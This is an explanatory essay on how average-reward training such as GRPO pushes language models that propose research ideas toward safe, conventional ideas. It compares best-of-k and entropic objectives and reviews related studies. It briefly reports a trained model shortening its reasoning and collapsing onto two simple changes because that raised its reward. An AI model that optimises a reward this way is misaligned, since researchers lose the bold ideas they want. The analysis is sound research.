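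DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same result and samples new ones. With groups of 64 bold attempts, getting one usable group would take about 135 attempts on average. Discarding groups also raises the success rate in those that remain from 1% to 2.1%, which makes a success look less unusual than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses the bias that comes from keeping only groups with mixed results, and shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

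### GRPO and the size of a success

The division by the standard deviation does much more damage when payoffs vary widely. Suppose one attempt in a group of $G$ earns a reward of $c$ and all the others earn zero. The mean is $c/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2}{G}-\frac{c^2}{G^2}}=\frac{c\sqrt{G-1}}{G}.$$

The advantage of the successful attempt is therefore

$$\frac{c-c/G}{c\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}.$$

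The payoff $c$ cancels out of the advantage, so in a group of 64 attempts, a lone success has an advantage of about 7.9 whether its reward is 10 or 1,000. A safe idea worth 1 gets the same advantage if the other 63 attempts are failed bold ideas. In a group of $G$ attempts, no attempt's advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, whatever the rewards.

In the mixed group of 32 safe and 32 bold attempts, the division reverses the average push.

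| Bold successes | Probability | Push without division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 23.4% | +1.31 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 3.7% | +2.88 | +0.08 |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | +4.6 | +0.11 |
| Average | | +0.25 | −0.35 |

When every bold idea fails, the rewards vary little, so dividing by their standard deviation doubles the push towards safe ideas. When one succeeds, its large reward raises the standard deviation, and the division shrinks the push towards bold ideas to a twenty-fifth of its size. Making successes more valuable hardly helps, because the average push would be about −0.34 even if each success earned a reward of a million.

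Larger groups help in this example because the standard deviation varies less between them, so dividing by it changes the size of the updates more than their direction. With half the attempts bold, the average push becomes positive at about 700 attempts per group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. A bold idea paired with a safe one then gets +1 in 1% of cases and −1 in 99%.

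Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") and RLOO are two GRPO variants that don't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the others in its group and, as Bay and Yearick show, gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor. Either would restore the positive average push in the table. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal but keeps the division, so its advantages still don't reflect the size of a success.

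The division was originally dropped for a different reason. It gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains. That extra weight can help with hard problems when every success is worth the same. According to Bay and Yearick's formula for large groups, an improvement counts five times as much on a problem with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% rate. In their simulated training run, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%.

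The division can therefore favour difficult problems while penalising bold ideas about any one problem. For research, the penalty on bold ideas probably matters more, because a model often proposes many ideas for the same codebase and their payoffs differ greatly.

The effect of dropping the division also depends on the reward scale. With rewards of 0 or 1, the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight would fall to about a third of its former value, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The advantage of a lone payoff of 200 in a group of 64 would rise from 7.9 to 197. Someone who switches methods may therefore also have to change the training step size.

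### Caps, bounded metrics and labels

Rewards can also lose information about large payoffs before GRPO sees them. Let $r(x)$ be the reward for a payoff of $x$, with a reward of zero for a payoff of zero. An average-reward learner prefers the bold idea only if

$$0.01\,r(200)>r(1).$$

A payoff of 200 must therefore earn more than 100 times the reward for a payoff of 1. The learner is neutral about variation in the reward, but it acts as if it were averse to risk in payoffs when the reward grows more slowly than the payoff.

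Engineers sometimes clip rewards, replacing anything above a limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 10, the bold idea's average reward falls from 2 to 0.1, a tenth of the safe idea's. Any limit below 100 makes the safe idea look better. Many GRPO implementations also clip the updates. When the trainer reuses a batch, an attempt with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set proportion, however large the advantage is.

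Bounded metrics, such as accuracy, compress rewards even when no one sets a limit. In the mathematics task that Si and colleagues used, the baseline accuracy was 48%, so the best possible idea could earn only about 2.1 times the baseline reward, even if its method later proved very valuable on harder problems. Win-or-lose labels, like ranks, discard the size of a success altogether.

Compressing rewards can change how ideas rank even without a heavy tail, but it matters most when a few large payoffs account for much of the value. If every payoff lay between 1 and 1.1, taking logarithms would make almost no difference. More data can't undo a cap or a label, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the compressed reward. The remedy is to make the reward proportional to something closer to the idea's value, such as the compute saved. Average rewards then become noisy again, a problem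 that compression was often meant to avoid.

### Failed implementations

An experiment can fail because the idea is bad or because nobody implemented it properly. Si and colleagues gave a reward of zero to any idea whose implementation failed. The baseline language model had a loss of 3.255, so its reward, one divided by the loss, was 0.307. The best idea from their search had a loss of 3.141 and a reward of 0.318. Compared with the baseline, a failed run lost about 27 times as much reward as the best idea gained. A learner could therefore gain far more by avoiding failed runs than by finding better ideas.

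Whether an implementation works depends partly on which model writes it. In the mathematics task, 84% of the ideas that Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed ran successfully when the same model implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. If accuracy was otherwise similar, switching to GPT-5 cut the ideas' expected reward by about half.

Suppose a simple change runs 90% of the time and leaves accuracy at the baseline of 48%. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.48 ≈ 0.43. A complex idea that runs 42% of the time would average 0.42 even if it raised accuracy to 100%. Training on this reward would therefore favour the simple change over the complex one, even though the simple change doesn't improve accuracy.

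Complex ideas seem more likely to fail. Si and colleagues found that ideas produced after longer reasoning ran less often, and they suspect that those ideas were more complex. The penalty is partly fair, since an idea that nobody can implement is worth nothing to a laboratory for now. But a better programmer, or next year's coding model, may be able to make it work, and a learner that has already stopped choosing such ideas won't learn whether they work.

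This cause would remain even if every working idea had a small, predictable payoff, and repeating the training with the same implementer would only produce the same low score. Extra attempts at implementing each idea help because they make a working version more likely. Another option is to give failures the baseline's reward, since the laboratory can go back to its old code. A complex idea that reaches 69.4% accuracy when it works would then average 0.57, compared with 0.48 for the simple change. But the learner would lose nothing by proposing impossible ideas, so some smaller penalty is probably still needed.

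### When only the best result counts

The average may be the wrong target even when ideas are implemented perfectly and the averages are exact and uncompressed. A laboratory that tests 100 optimizers will usually adopt only one. The best of 100 safe ideas is worth 1. With 100 bold ideas, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, so the expected value of the best is about 127.

Bold ideas can be the better choice here even when they are worse on average. Suppose a success paid only 20, so that a bold idea was worth 0.2 on average. An average-reward learner would correctly prefer the safe idea. But the best of 100 bold ideas would still be worth about 12.7 in expectation. In general, with a success payoff of $c$ and $k$ tests, bold ideas give the better result if

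$$c\,(1-0.99^k)>1.$$

With one test, $c$ has to exceed 100. With 100 tests, it only has to exceed about 1.6.

Variation in payoffs is enough to cause this mismatch, even without heavy tails. If risky ideas had normally distributed payoffs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 100 would still average about 2.5. Better estimates of the mean would only make a learner trained on average reward choose the safe idea more consistently. Training for the best of $k$ attempts changes the objective from the average payoff to the expected highest payoff.

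Si and colleagues argue that one breakthrough matters more for discovery than many safe ideas that do well on average. This is convincing when ideas compete to fill the same role, as alternative architectures usually do, but less so when a laboratory can combine many improvements. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants kept adding small gains to the same program, so their total mattered more than the single best idea.

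### One lucky success

Learning from outcomes can also make a learner too bold. Suppose a success pays 80 instead of 200, so a bold idea is worth 0.8 on average, less than the safe idea's 1. After 50 trials, about 40% of learners have seen at least one success and estimate the bold idea's value at 1.6 or more, so they keep choosing bold ideas. A learner with exactly one success at that point takes about 155 more trials, on average, before the estimate falls below 1.

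The learner eventually corrects this mistake because it keeps testing the option it overrates. By then it has lost about 31 in total payoff compared with choosing safe ideas. But a small laboratory or a doctoral student may not have another 155 trials. A heavier tail can also make the error last much longer. For example, after one payoff of 10,000, the sample mean stays above 1 until trial 10,000, even if every other trial fails.

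The opposite kind of skew can have the same effect. An idea that usually gives a small gain but occasionally ruins an expensive training run will look good in most small samples, so a learner may keep using it until it first ruins a run.

A generator can also get stuck on bold ideas. If one success moves it so far that it proposes only bold ideas, later groups contain no safe ones. When every idea in a group fails, the group gives no training signal, so nothing moves the model back. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases this risk, because a lone success then has an advantage about 25 times as large. Keeping a few safe ideas in every group would help, since they would score above the failures.

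## What happened when models and scientists were rewarded for results

If training on average results favours safe ideas, a model that learns from its own experiments should improve its average results but not its best ones. Si and colleagues found this pattern in January 2026, when they trained a model with a reward based on the results of its experiments. But the reward penalised failed experiments much more than it rewarded good ideas, which weakens the finding as evidence about heavy tails. Studies also find that scientists favour conventional work, though for partly different reasons.

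### A model trained on its own experiments

Si and colleagues used standard GRPO to train the idea generator, Qwen3-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. For each of their two tasks, the model received a single prompt containing the baseline code and a request to improve it. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an idea, and only the idea went to the automated executor. The reward was one divided by the loss for the language-model task and the accuracy for the mathematics task. Failed experiments received a reward of zero.

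They tested ideas in large groups to keep the training stable. In each round, they tested 256 ideas for the mathematics task, on one processor each, and 128 ideas for the language-model task, on eight processors each, using 1,024 processors in parallel for the latter.

| | Mathematics task | Language-model task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per round | 256 | 128 |
| Rounds | 40 | 68 |
| Average reward, start to end | 0.253 to 0.343 | 0.194 to 0.246 |
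| Reward for the unchanged baseline | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Best reward in each round | No clear upward trend | No clear upward trend |

Even after training, the average proposal scored lower than the unchanged baseline code. For the language-model task, Si and colleagues also report the improvement as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These figures are one divided by the average reward, which counts failures as zero, so they don't show the typical loss of experiments that ran.

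The average reward on this task rose by 0.052, nearly five times the 0.011 gap between the baseline and the best idea from a separate search, so ideas that beat the baseline can't explain the rise. The model must have learned to avoid ideas that failed or did much worse than the baseline. If the ideas that ran were about as good as the baseline, the share of ideas that ran rose from about 63% to 80%.

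The proposals also became much less varied. In the first round of the language-model task, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes. These were replacing one method of normalising values inside the network (RMSNorm) with another (LayerNorm), and evaluating an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's recent versions instead of the latest version alone. By the last round, these two changes made up 119 of the 128 ideas, so the number of other ideas had fallen from 77 to 9. If each of those other ideas had a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, the chance of getting at least one per round would have dropped from 54% to 9%.

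The reasoning before each idea also got shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model could earn more reward by shortening its reasoning.

Some of this convergence was sensible. In the search, all three models' best recipes for the language-model task included an EMA, so the model had settled partly on a useful component. The best reward per round also didn't clearly fall, even though the other ideas nearly disappeared. Perhaps few of the discarded ideas had been large successes.

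### Failed remedies and a better search

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task. Adding ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt brought no significant improvement in the early rounds. A bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking but didn't raise the total reward. When they penalised proposals that shared many words with the previous round's ideas, the proposals stayed varied and their reward generally rose, but it was not markedly higher than in the main run. They stopped all three runs early, so benefits might have appeared later.

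Evolutionary search did better without changing the model's parameters. After a first round of new ideas, the model was asked to produce part of each batch by combining and varying earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline. For the rest, it was shown a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The share devoted to combining successes started at half and grew over ten rounds.

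On the mathematics task, the best recipe from the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found it by the second round after the initial batch, leaving out two standard parts of GRPO and then tuning the remaining settings. On the language-model task, the best recipe took 19.7 minutes, far slower than the best human entry in the speedrun, which took about 2.1 minutes. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving with more rounds. Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early, so the search could also get stuck.

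The search tested 500 or 800 ideas per model, compared with about 10,200 and 8,700 in the reinforcement learning runs. But it used stronger models than Qwen3-30B, which probably accounts for part of the difference in results. In a fairer comparison using only GPT-5 and the same number of ideas, the search clearly beat independent proposals once it had one round of results to build on.

Building on earlier results may be the main advantage. The best language-model recipe, from Opus, combined wider layers, extra connections between layers, an exponential moving average (EMA) and several changes to the training settings. In the main reinforcement learning run, every proposal started from the baseline code, so the model had no direct way to combine successful changes.

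The search also shows that the type of idea with the better average result can differ from the type that produces the best single result. Si and colleagues separated changes to existing settings from algorithmic changes, which needed new code. These are the losses on the language-model task, where lower is better.

| Model | Settings, average | Settings, best | Algorithmic, average | Algorithmic, best |
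|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, settings changes did better on average. Algorithmic changes gave the best result for two models and tied for the third, but there were more of them, so they had more chances. Maximising average reward would therefore favour settings changes. But the best algorithmic ideas beat the best settings changes by less than 1%, so there is little sign of a heavy tail on this scale.

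### A heavy tail or a failure penalty?

On the language-model task, the reward could hardly have had a heavy upper tail, however good the ideas were. An idea would have had to halve the loss, to about 1.63, to earn twice the baseline's reward. That is below 1.9, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated as the lowest loss any model could reach on their own data.

Compared with a change that ran but improved nothing, a failed run lowered the reward about 27 times as much as the search's best idea would have raised it. When training began, the average reward was 0.194. A proposal that matched the search's best loss of 3.141 would have scored 0.124 above that average, and one that ran but improved nothing would have scored 0.113 above it. GRPO would therefore have reinforced the best known idea only about 10% more strongly than a useless change. The best idea would also have had to run at least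 96.5% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a useless change that always ran.

The failure penalty therefore seems to be the main cause of the collapse on this task. The collapse would probably have happened even without heavy-tailed payoffs, and it isn't evidence that the model lost rare, very valuable ideas.

The penalty explains less on the mathematics task, where a failure lowered the score by 0.48, only about 2.2 times the 0.214 that the search's best recipe gained. That recipe would have beaten the starting average by nearly twice as much as an idea that left accuracy unchanged, and it could have failed up to 31% of the time and still scored above the baseline on average. Yet the best reward didn't rise on this task either. Qwen3-30B may rarely have proposed anything that good, or it may have needed earlier results to build on. Si and colleagues suggest two possible causes,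 a lack of diversity in the original model and the absence of any reward for exploring.

The experiments show that average reward can rise a lot while the best result stays flat, but they are only weak evidence that heavy-tailed payoffs were the reason.

### A better executor or a better objective

These causes need different remedies. In their study of research directions, Trehan and Chopra gave two language models a summary of a project that matches this one, and the models chose different next steps. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on the training objective, because more than 90% of ideas already ran. GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the executor, because complex ideas still failed too often for the model to learn from them.

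A better executor might still help, despite the 90% figure. That figure covers only Claude models implementing their own ideas on the language-model task. Qwen3-30B's low average reward suggests that its proposals failed much more often. Ideas that fail to run can also be good. For example, Opus proposed mixing the previous two or three tokens into each token's representation before the attention step, but the executor couldn't get the idea to run. Si and colleagues compare it to the "canon layer" in a recent paper by Allen-Zhu.

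A better executor would also make good ideas stand out more in GRPO. Suppose 63% of the ideas in a group run and match the baseline, and the rest fail. An idea that matches the best loss from the search is only about 0.8 standard deviations above the group's mean. If every idea runs and the other 127 match the baseline, that idea is 11.3 standard deviations above the mean. The real effect would be smaller, because many ideas that run make the loss worse.

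But even with a perfect executor, training would still aim to raise the average reward. Even without failures, algorithmic changes did worse on average than settings changes, so this training could still discourage them. An objective that counts only the best result in a group would ignore failures as long as something else in the group worked. It would not help an idea that never runs, so better execution and this objective seem to complement each other.

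### More reliable answers, fewer solvable problems

Si and colleagues compare the collapse to an earlier finding in mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. Researchers measure performance there with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

It is the simplest version of judging a model by its best result, because every success is worth the same.

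*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

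Guessing probably doesn't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in one benchmark. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Making the trained model's output as random as the original's helped only slightly, as did raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32.

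They also compared six training algorithms by how far each trained model's single-attempt score fell short of the original model's score with 256 attempts. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, was 43.9 points short, and RLOO, which doesn't, was 42.6 short. This small difference makes sense when all successes are worth the same, because there are no unusually large payoffs for the division to scale down, so the result doesn't show that the division is harmless in research.

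Later work suggests the effect is real but less common than it appeared in the first graphs. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that scores for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars can't show that two curves cross. Yang retested nine public models, including four from the original study. All four appeared to fall behind their original versions between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one passed the stricter test. It passed narrowly, and no longer passed after a correction for the number of comparisons.

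Limits on answer length had also distorted some comparisons, because the original models often wrote longer answers and were cut off. Yang therefore allowed longer answers on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training data. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters led their original models by 8 and 11 points at one attempt but fell behind by about 2 points at 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. In separate training runs, four versions of GRPO fell behind the original model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

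The losses came from a small minority of problems. The original model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one of the new models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. Across the models that Yang studied, the whole loss came from 2–3% of the problems the original could solve, because the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to each of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes, from one family of models, that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when it isn't. Qwen3-30B came to repeat the same two changes in a similar way.

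The loss isn't inevitable either. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the original model eventually overtakes a trained one if the hardest problems have no strong alternative solution. This happened in all 400 test cases that met the condition and in none of the 400 that didn't.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever makes a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that training did make some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times. These gains didn't show in the total because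 a larger number of other problems were no longer solved after training.

Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training data, a model's single-attempt success on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues blame the fall on training too long on problems the model can already solve. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, success within 256 attempts rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

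Tasks with several steps may leave a model more to discover. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching for documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the original. It solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

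All of these studies used answers that were right or wrong, so training can narrow what a model tries even when every success is worth the same. This narrowing would do more harm in research with heavy-tailed payoffs, where a lost idea might have been worth more than everything the model kept.

### Scientists and risky work

Scientists also learn from what gets funded, published and cited. In the chemistry study by Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), unexplored topics offered a better chance of high impact, but safer work probably rewarded the individual researcher more. If so, caution is a reasonable choice for a researcher, but a field that builds on its best results may still want more people to take the risk. In the earlier example, bold ideas were worse on average, but the best of 100 was much better.

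Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied funding that is more tolerant of failure. They compared publications by scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which aims to support frontier research, with those by scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured novelty by the age of each paper's keywords and how unusual the keyword combinations were. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the Howard Hughes scientists did more novel work with more variable results, both hits and flops.

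The flops suggest that the institute didn't simply pick better scientists, who would probably have had more hits and fewer flops. But it may have picked people who already liked risky projects, which would produce more of both. The terms of its funding could also explain the pattern, since its grants last longer and it doesn't require preliminary results or expect early ones. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether selection or the funding terms made the difference.

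Other studies follow scientists over time, which reduces this problem. Researchers tend to do more novel work after they get tenure, probably because failure is then less of a threat to their careers, although greater age and experience could also explain the change. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) studied applicants to the European Research Council, which explicitly aims to fund risky research. Early-career applicants who won grants went on to do more highly novel work than those who didn't, partly because the rejected applicants cut back on it. Veugelers and colleagues think the rejected applicants were preparing safer proposals for their next attempt. This response to rejection is probably the closest human parallel to a training update, though the lack of grant money may itself have forced some applicants to drop ambitious projects.

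Several studies find that reviewers and funders penalise novelty.

- In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave worse evaluations to more novel proposals, mainly because they marked down the most novel ones.
- Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that NIH grants whose first results reflected more risk-taking were 4–9.5% less likely to be renewed. Some of the scientists may not have applied for renewal, but the effect looks too large for that to explain all of it.
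- At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Feliciani and colleagues (2026) found that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than others with the same score and budget, when the average funding rate was 21.4%.

Judging work by its citations can also penalise novelty, at least early on. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that novel papers took longer to become highly cited and appeared in journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. A judge trained on early citations would therefore tend to underrate novel papers.

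These lower scores may be accurate on average if novel proposals fail more often, and nobody sees what the rejected ones would have achieved. The novel papers in the citation study were cited more on average, and their citation counts varied more, which suggests that some caution is misplaced. But that study covered only published papers, so it missed projects that never produced one. Novelty is also hard to measure, since a proposal can combine unusual keywords without containing a bold idea.

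The comparison with models is limited in several ways. Reviewers judge a proposal before anyone has done the work, so their dislike of novelty is not a direct effect of training on outcomes. Scientists have salaries and careers to protect, and they may sensibly avoid a risky project even when they know its average payoff is higher. Average-reward training creates no such incentive for a model, so its bias toward safer projects must come from how developers sample, score and implement its ideas.

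The cause is also much easier to test in a model than in a scientist, because a funder can't run the same scientist's career twice under different rewards. Researchers could start two copies of Qwen3-30B with the same parameters, give one copy zero for failed experiments and the other the baseline's reward, and repeat the comparison several times. Any consistent difference in what the copies proposed would come from the scoring rule.

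## Training for the best result instead of the average

Scoring failed experiments more gently would still leave the average as the target. A best-of-k objective, also written max@k, changes the target itself. The model makes $k$ attempts, and training raises the expected value of the best one:

$$J_k = E[\max(R_1,\dots,R_k)],$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. At $k=1$ this is the ordinary average reward. When every reward is 0 or 1, it is pass@k.

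### When the choice reverses

Suppose a safe idea always yields a payoff of 1, while a bold idea yields 50 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. The bold idea's mean payoff is 0.5, half the safe idea's. But the expected best of $k$ independent bold attempts is $50(1-0.99^k)$, which is 0.995 for two attempts and 1.485 for three, so three or more bold attempts have a higher expected best result than the same number of safe ones.

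A mixture does better still. One safe attempt and two bold ones have an expected best of 1.975, because the safe result is there to fall back on. A model that makes its attempts independently can't guarantee that split. If it proposes a bold idea with probability $q$, the expected best of three is

$$50-49(1-0.01q)^3-(0.99q)^3,$$

which peaks at about 1.69 when $q$ is about 0.71. Training for the best of three should therefore make this model mostly bold but leave it some safe ideas. At $k=100$ the ideal share of bold ideas is above 99%.

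### Credit for raising the maximum

*Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for an attempt's advantage, its score in the update, under a best-of-$k$ objective. The advantage is the average maximum reward over all sets of $k$ attempts from the group that include the attempt, minus the same average over all sets of $k$ that leave it out. An attempt therefore has a positive advantage only if including it raises the average maximum.

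The table applies this to a group of two safe and two bold attempts, with $k=3$. For the average-reward objective, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward.

| Attempt | Both bold ideas fail: average reward | Both fail: best of 3 | One bold idea succeeds: average reward | One succeeds: best of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +0.5 | 0 | −12 | −16.3 |
| Failed bold | −0.5 | 0 | −13 | −16.3 |
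| Successful bold | | | +37 | +49 |

Both bold ideas fail 98% of the time. When they do, average-reward training moves the model towards safe ideas. Best-of-3 training doesn't change the model, because any three of the four attempts include a safe one and so have a maximum reward of 1.

If the trainer then divides these advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, they no longer reflect the size of the success. The learning signal also comes from fewer attempts, which makes it noisier.

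### The entropic objective

The entropic objective moves gradually from the mean to the maximum:

$$J_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\left[e^{\beta R}\right].$$

When β is close to zero, the objective is nearly the mean reward. As β grows, high rewards count for more, and the objective approaches the highest reward the model can get. The safe idea is worth 1 at every β. The bold idea with a possible reward of 50 is worth 0.65 at β = 0.01, 9.1 at β = 0.1 and 45.4 at β = 1, and it overtakes the safe idea at about β = 0.026. Multiplying all rewards by ten means β must be ten times smaller to have the same effect.

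Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, derive the advantage for this objective:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{group average of } e^{\beta R}}-1\right).$$

They tested it on a problem with 100 options, each with a fixed reward. The model started with a strong preference for options near one worth 0.6, while the best option, worth 1.0, was elsewhere. Average-reward training stayed at 0.6, but training with β of 4 or more reached 1.0. They also prove that an average-reward update can lower the probability of the best option when another option is above average. A large enough β prevents this, but raising β further makes each step towards the best option smaller.

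Unlike best-of-k, the entropic objective doesn't reward mixing safe and bold ideas. The expectation inside the logarithm is a plain average over the model's proposals, so the ideal model always proposes the kind of idea with the highest average $e^{\beta R}$. Training on this objective may still preserve more variety than training on average reward, but only because of how the model changes during training.

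### Exponentials and heavy tails

The entropic objective breaks down when rewards are heavy-tailed. An exponential grows faster than any power of $x$, so if the payoff $R$ has a Pareto distribution, $E[e^{\beta R}]$ is infinite at every positive β. The same is true if $R$ is lognormal.

The number computed from a batch of real attempts is always finite, but one attempt dominates it. Among 64 draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the largest is typically around 16 and the second largest around 10. At β = 1, the largest gets several hundred times the weight of the second. Larger batches make this worse. With 512 draws, the two largest are typically around 64 and 40, and the second has practically no influence. The model would learn from only one attempt per batch, even if the others were informative.

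The expected best-of-$k$ payoff is finite whenever the mean payoff is, because the largest of $k$ positive payoffs can't exceed their sum. Estimates of its gradient can still have infinite variance, as the sample mean can.

Another way out is to use the logarithm of the payoff as the reward. Then $e^{\beta R}$ is simply the payoff to the power β, and for a Pareto payoff $X$ with a minimum of 1,

$$E[X^{\beta}]=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\quad\text{for }\beta<\alpha.$$

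The objective is infinite when β is at or above α. At β = 1 it is the logarithm of the mean payoff, so it ranks kinds of ideas by their means. Even a small β can reverse the preference for safer ideas that logarithms produce. In the earlier example, a learner trained on average logarithms preferred a sure multiplier of 2 to a heavy-tailed kind of idea with a mean of 3. With β above about 0.11, it would prefer the heavy-tailed kind. But the estimate of $E[X^\beta]$ has finite variance only if β is below α/2, which is 0.75 here, so using β = 1 to rank by means brings back the noise of the sample mean.

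### TTT-Discover

The most striking results for this kind of training are in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026). Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on one problem while the model is trying to solve it. Only the best solution found matters, so the model's average performance can be very poor.

TTT-Discover uses the entropic objective with a β that changes during training. A fixed β was hard to choose because too large a value made early training unstable, while too small a value let the signal fade later, when improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting solution by limiting how far the reweighting can move the model from its current behaviour. This also limits how much one outlier can dominate a batch.

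The second component chooses which earlier solution each group of attempts should start from. Each stored solution $s$ gets the score

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward among the attempts that started from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if there have been no such attempts. Earlier versions of this rule used the average. $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher, $n(s)$ counts how often the search has built on $s$ or its descendants, and $T$ counts how often it has built on any solution. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, which keeps the search trying solutions it has rarely built on.

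Each run trained the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step in eight groups of 64. For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had the untrained model make the same total number of attempts, 25,600, independently and kept the best one.

| Problem | Previous best | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
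| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on H100 processors, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Same program on A100 processors (lower) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Programming contest, geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling (higher) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
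| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat the untrained model's best attempt on every row, sometimes by a wide margin. Its improvements over the previous best range from half the running time on A100s to about 0.005% in the scheduling contest. In the geometry contest, it started from another AI system's program and won by about 0.01%. It did not beat the record for the second inequality and only matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems. On the cell data, an open-source evolutionary search with the same model and number of attempts reached 0.70, so most of the gain there didn't require training.

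The most useful evidence about the objective comes from removing parts of the method, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did for the matrix program on H100s. These are the best running times in microseconds, measured with their own timer. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds on the same timer.

| Training | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
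| Average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Changing the objective made almost no difference when every attempt started afresh, but it cut the best time by about 40% compared with average-reward training when attempts could build on earlier solutions. Reusing solutions had a larger effect than changing the objective, which fits the success of evolutionary search in the experiments by Si and colleagues. The best time was 1,484 with a constant β and 1,329 with a simpler rule for picking starting points. The table seems to cover only one problem, with a single run per setting, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

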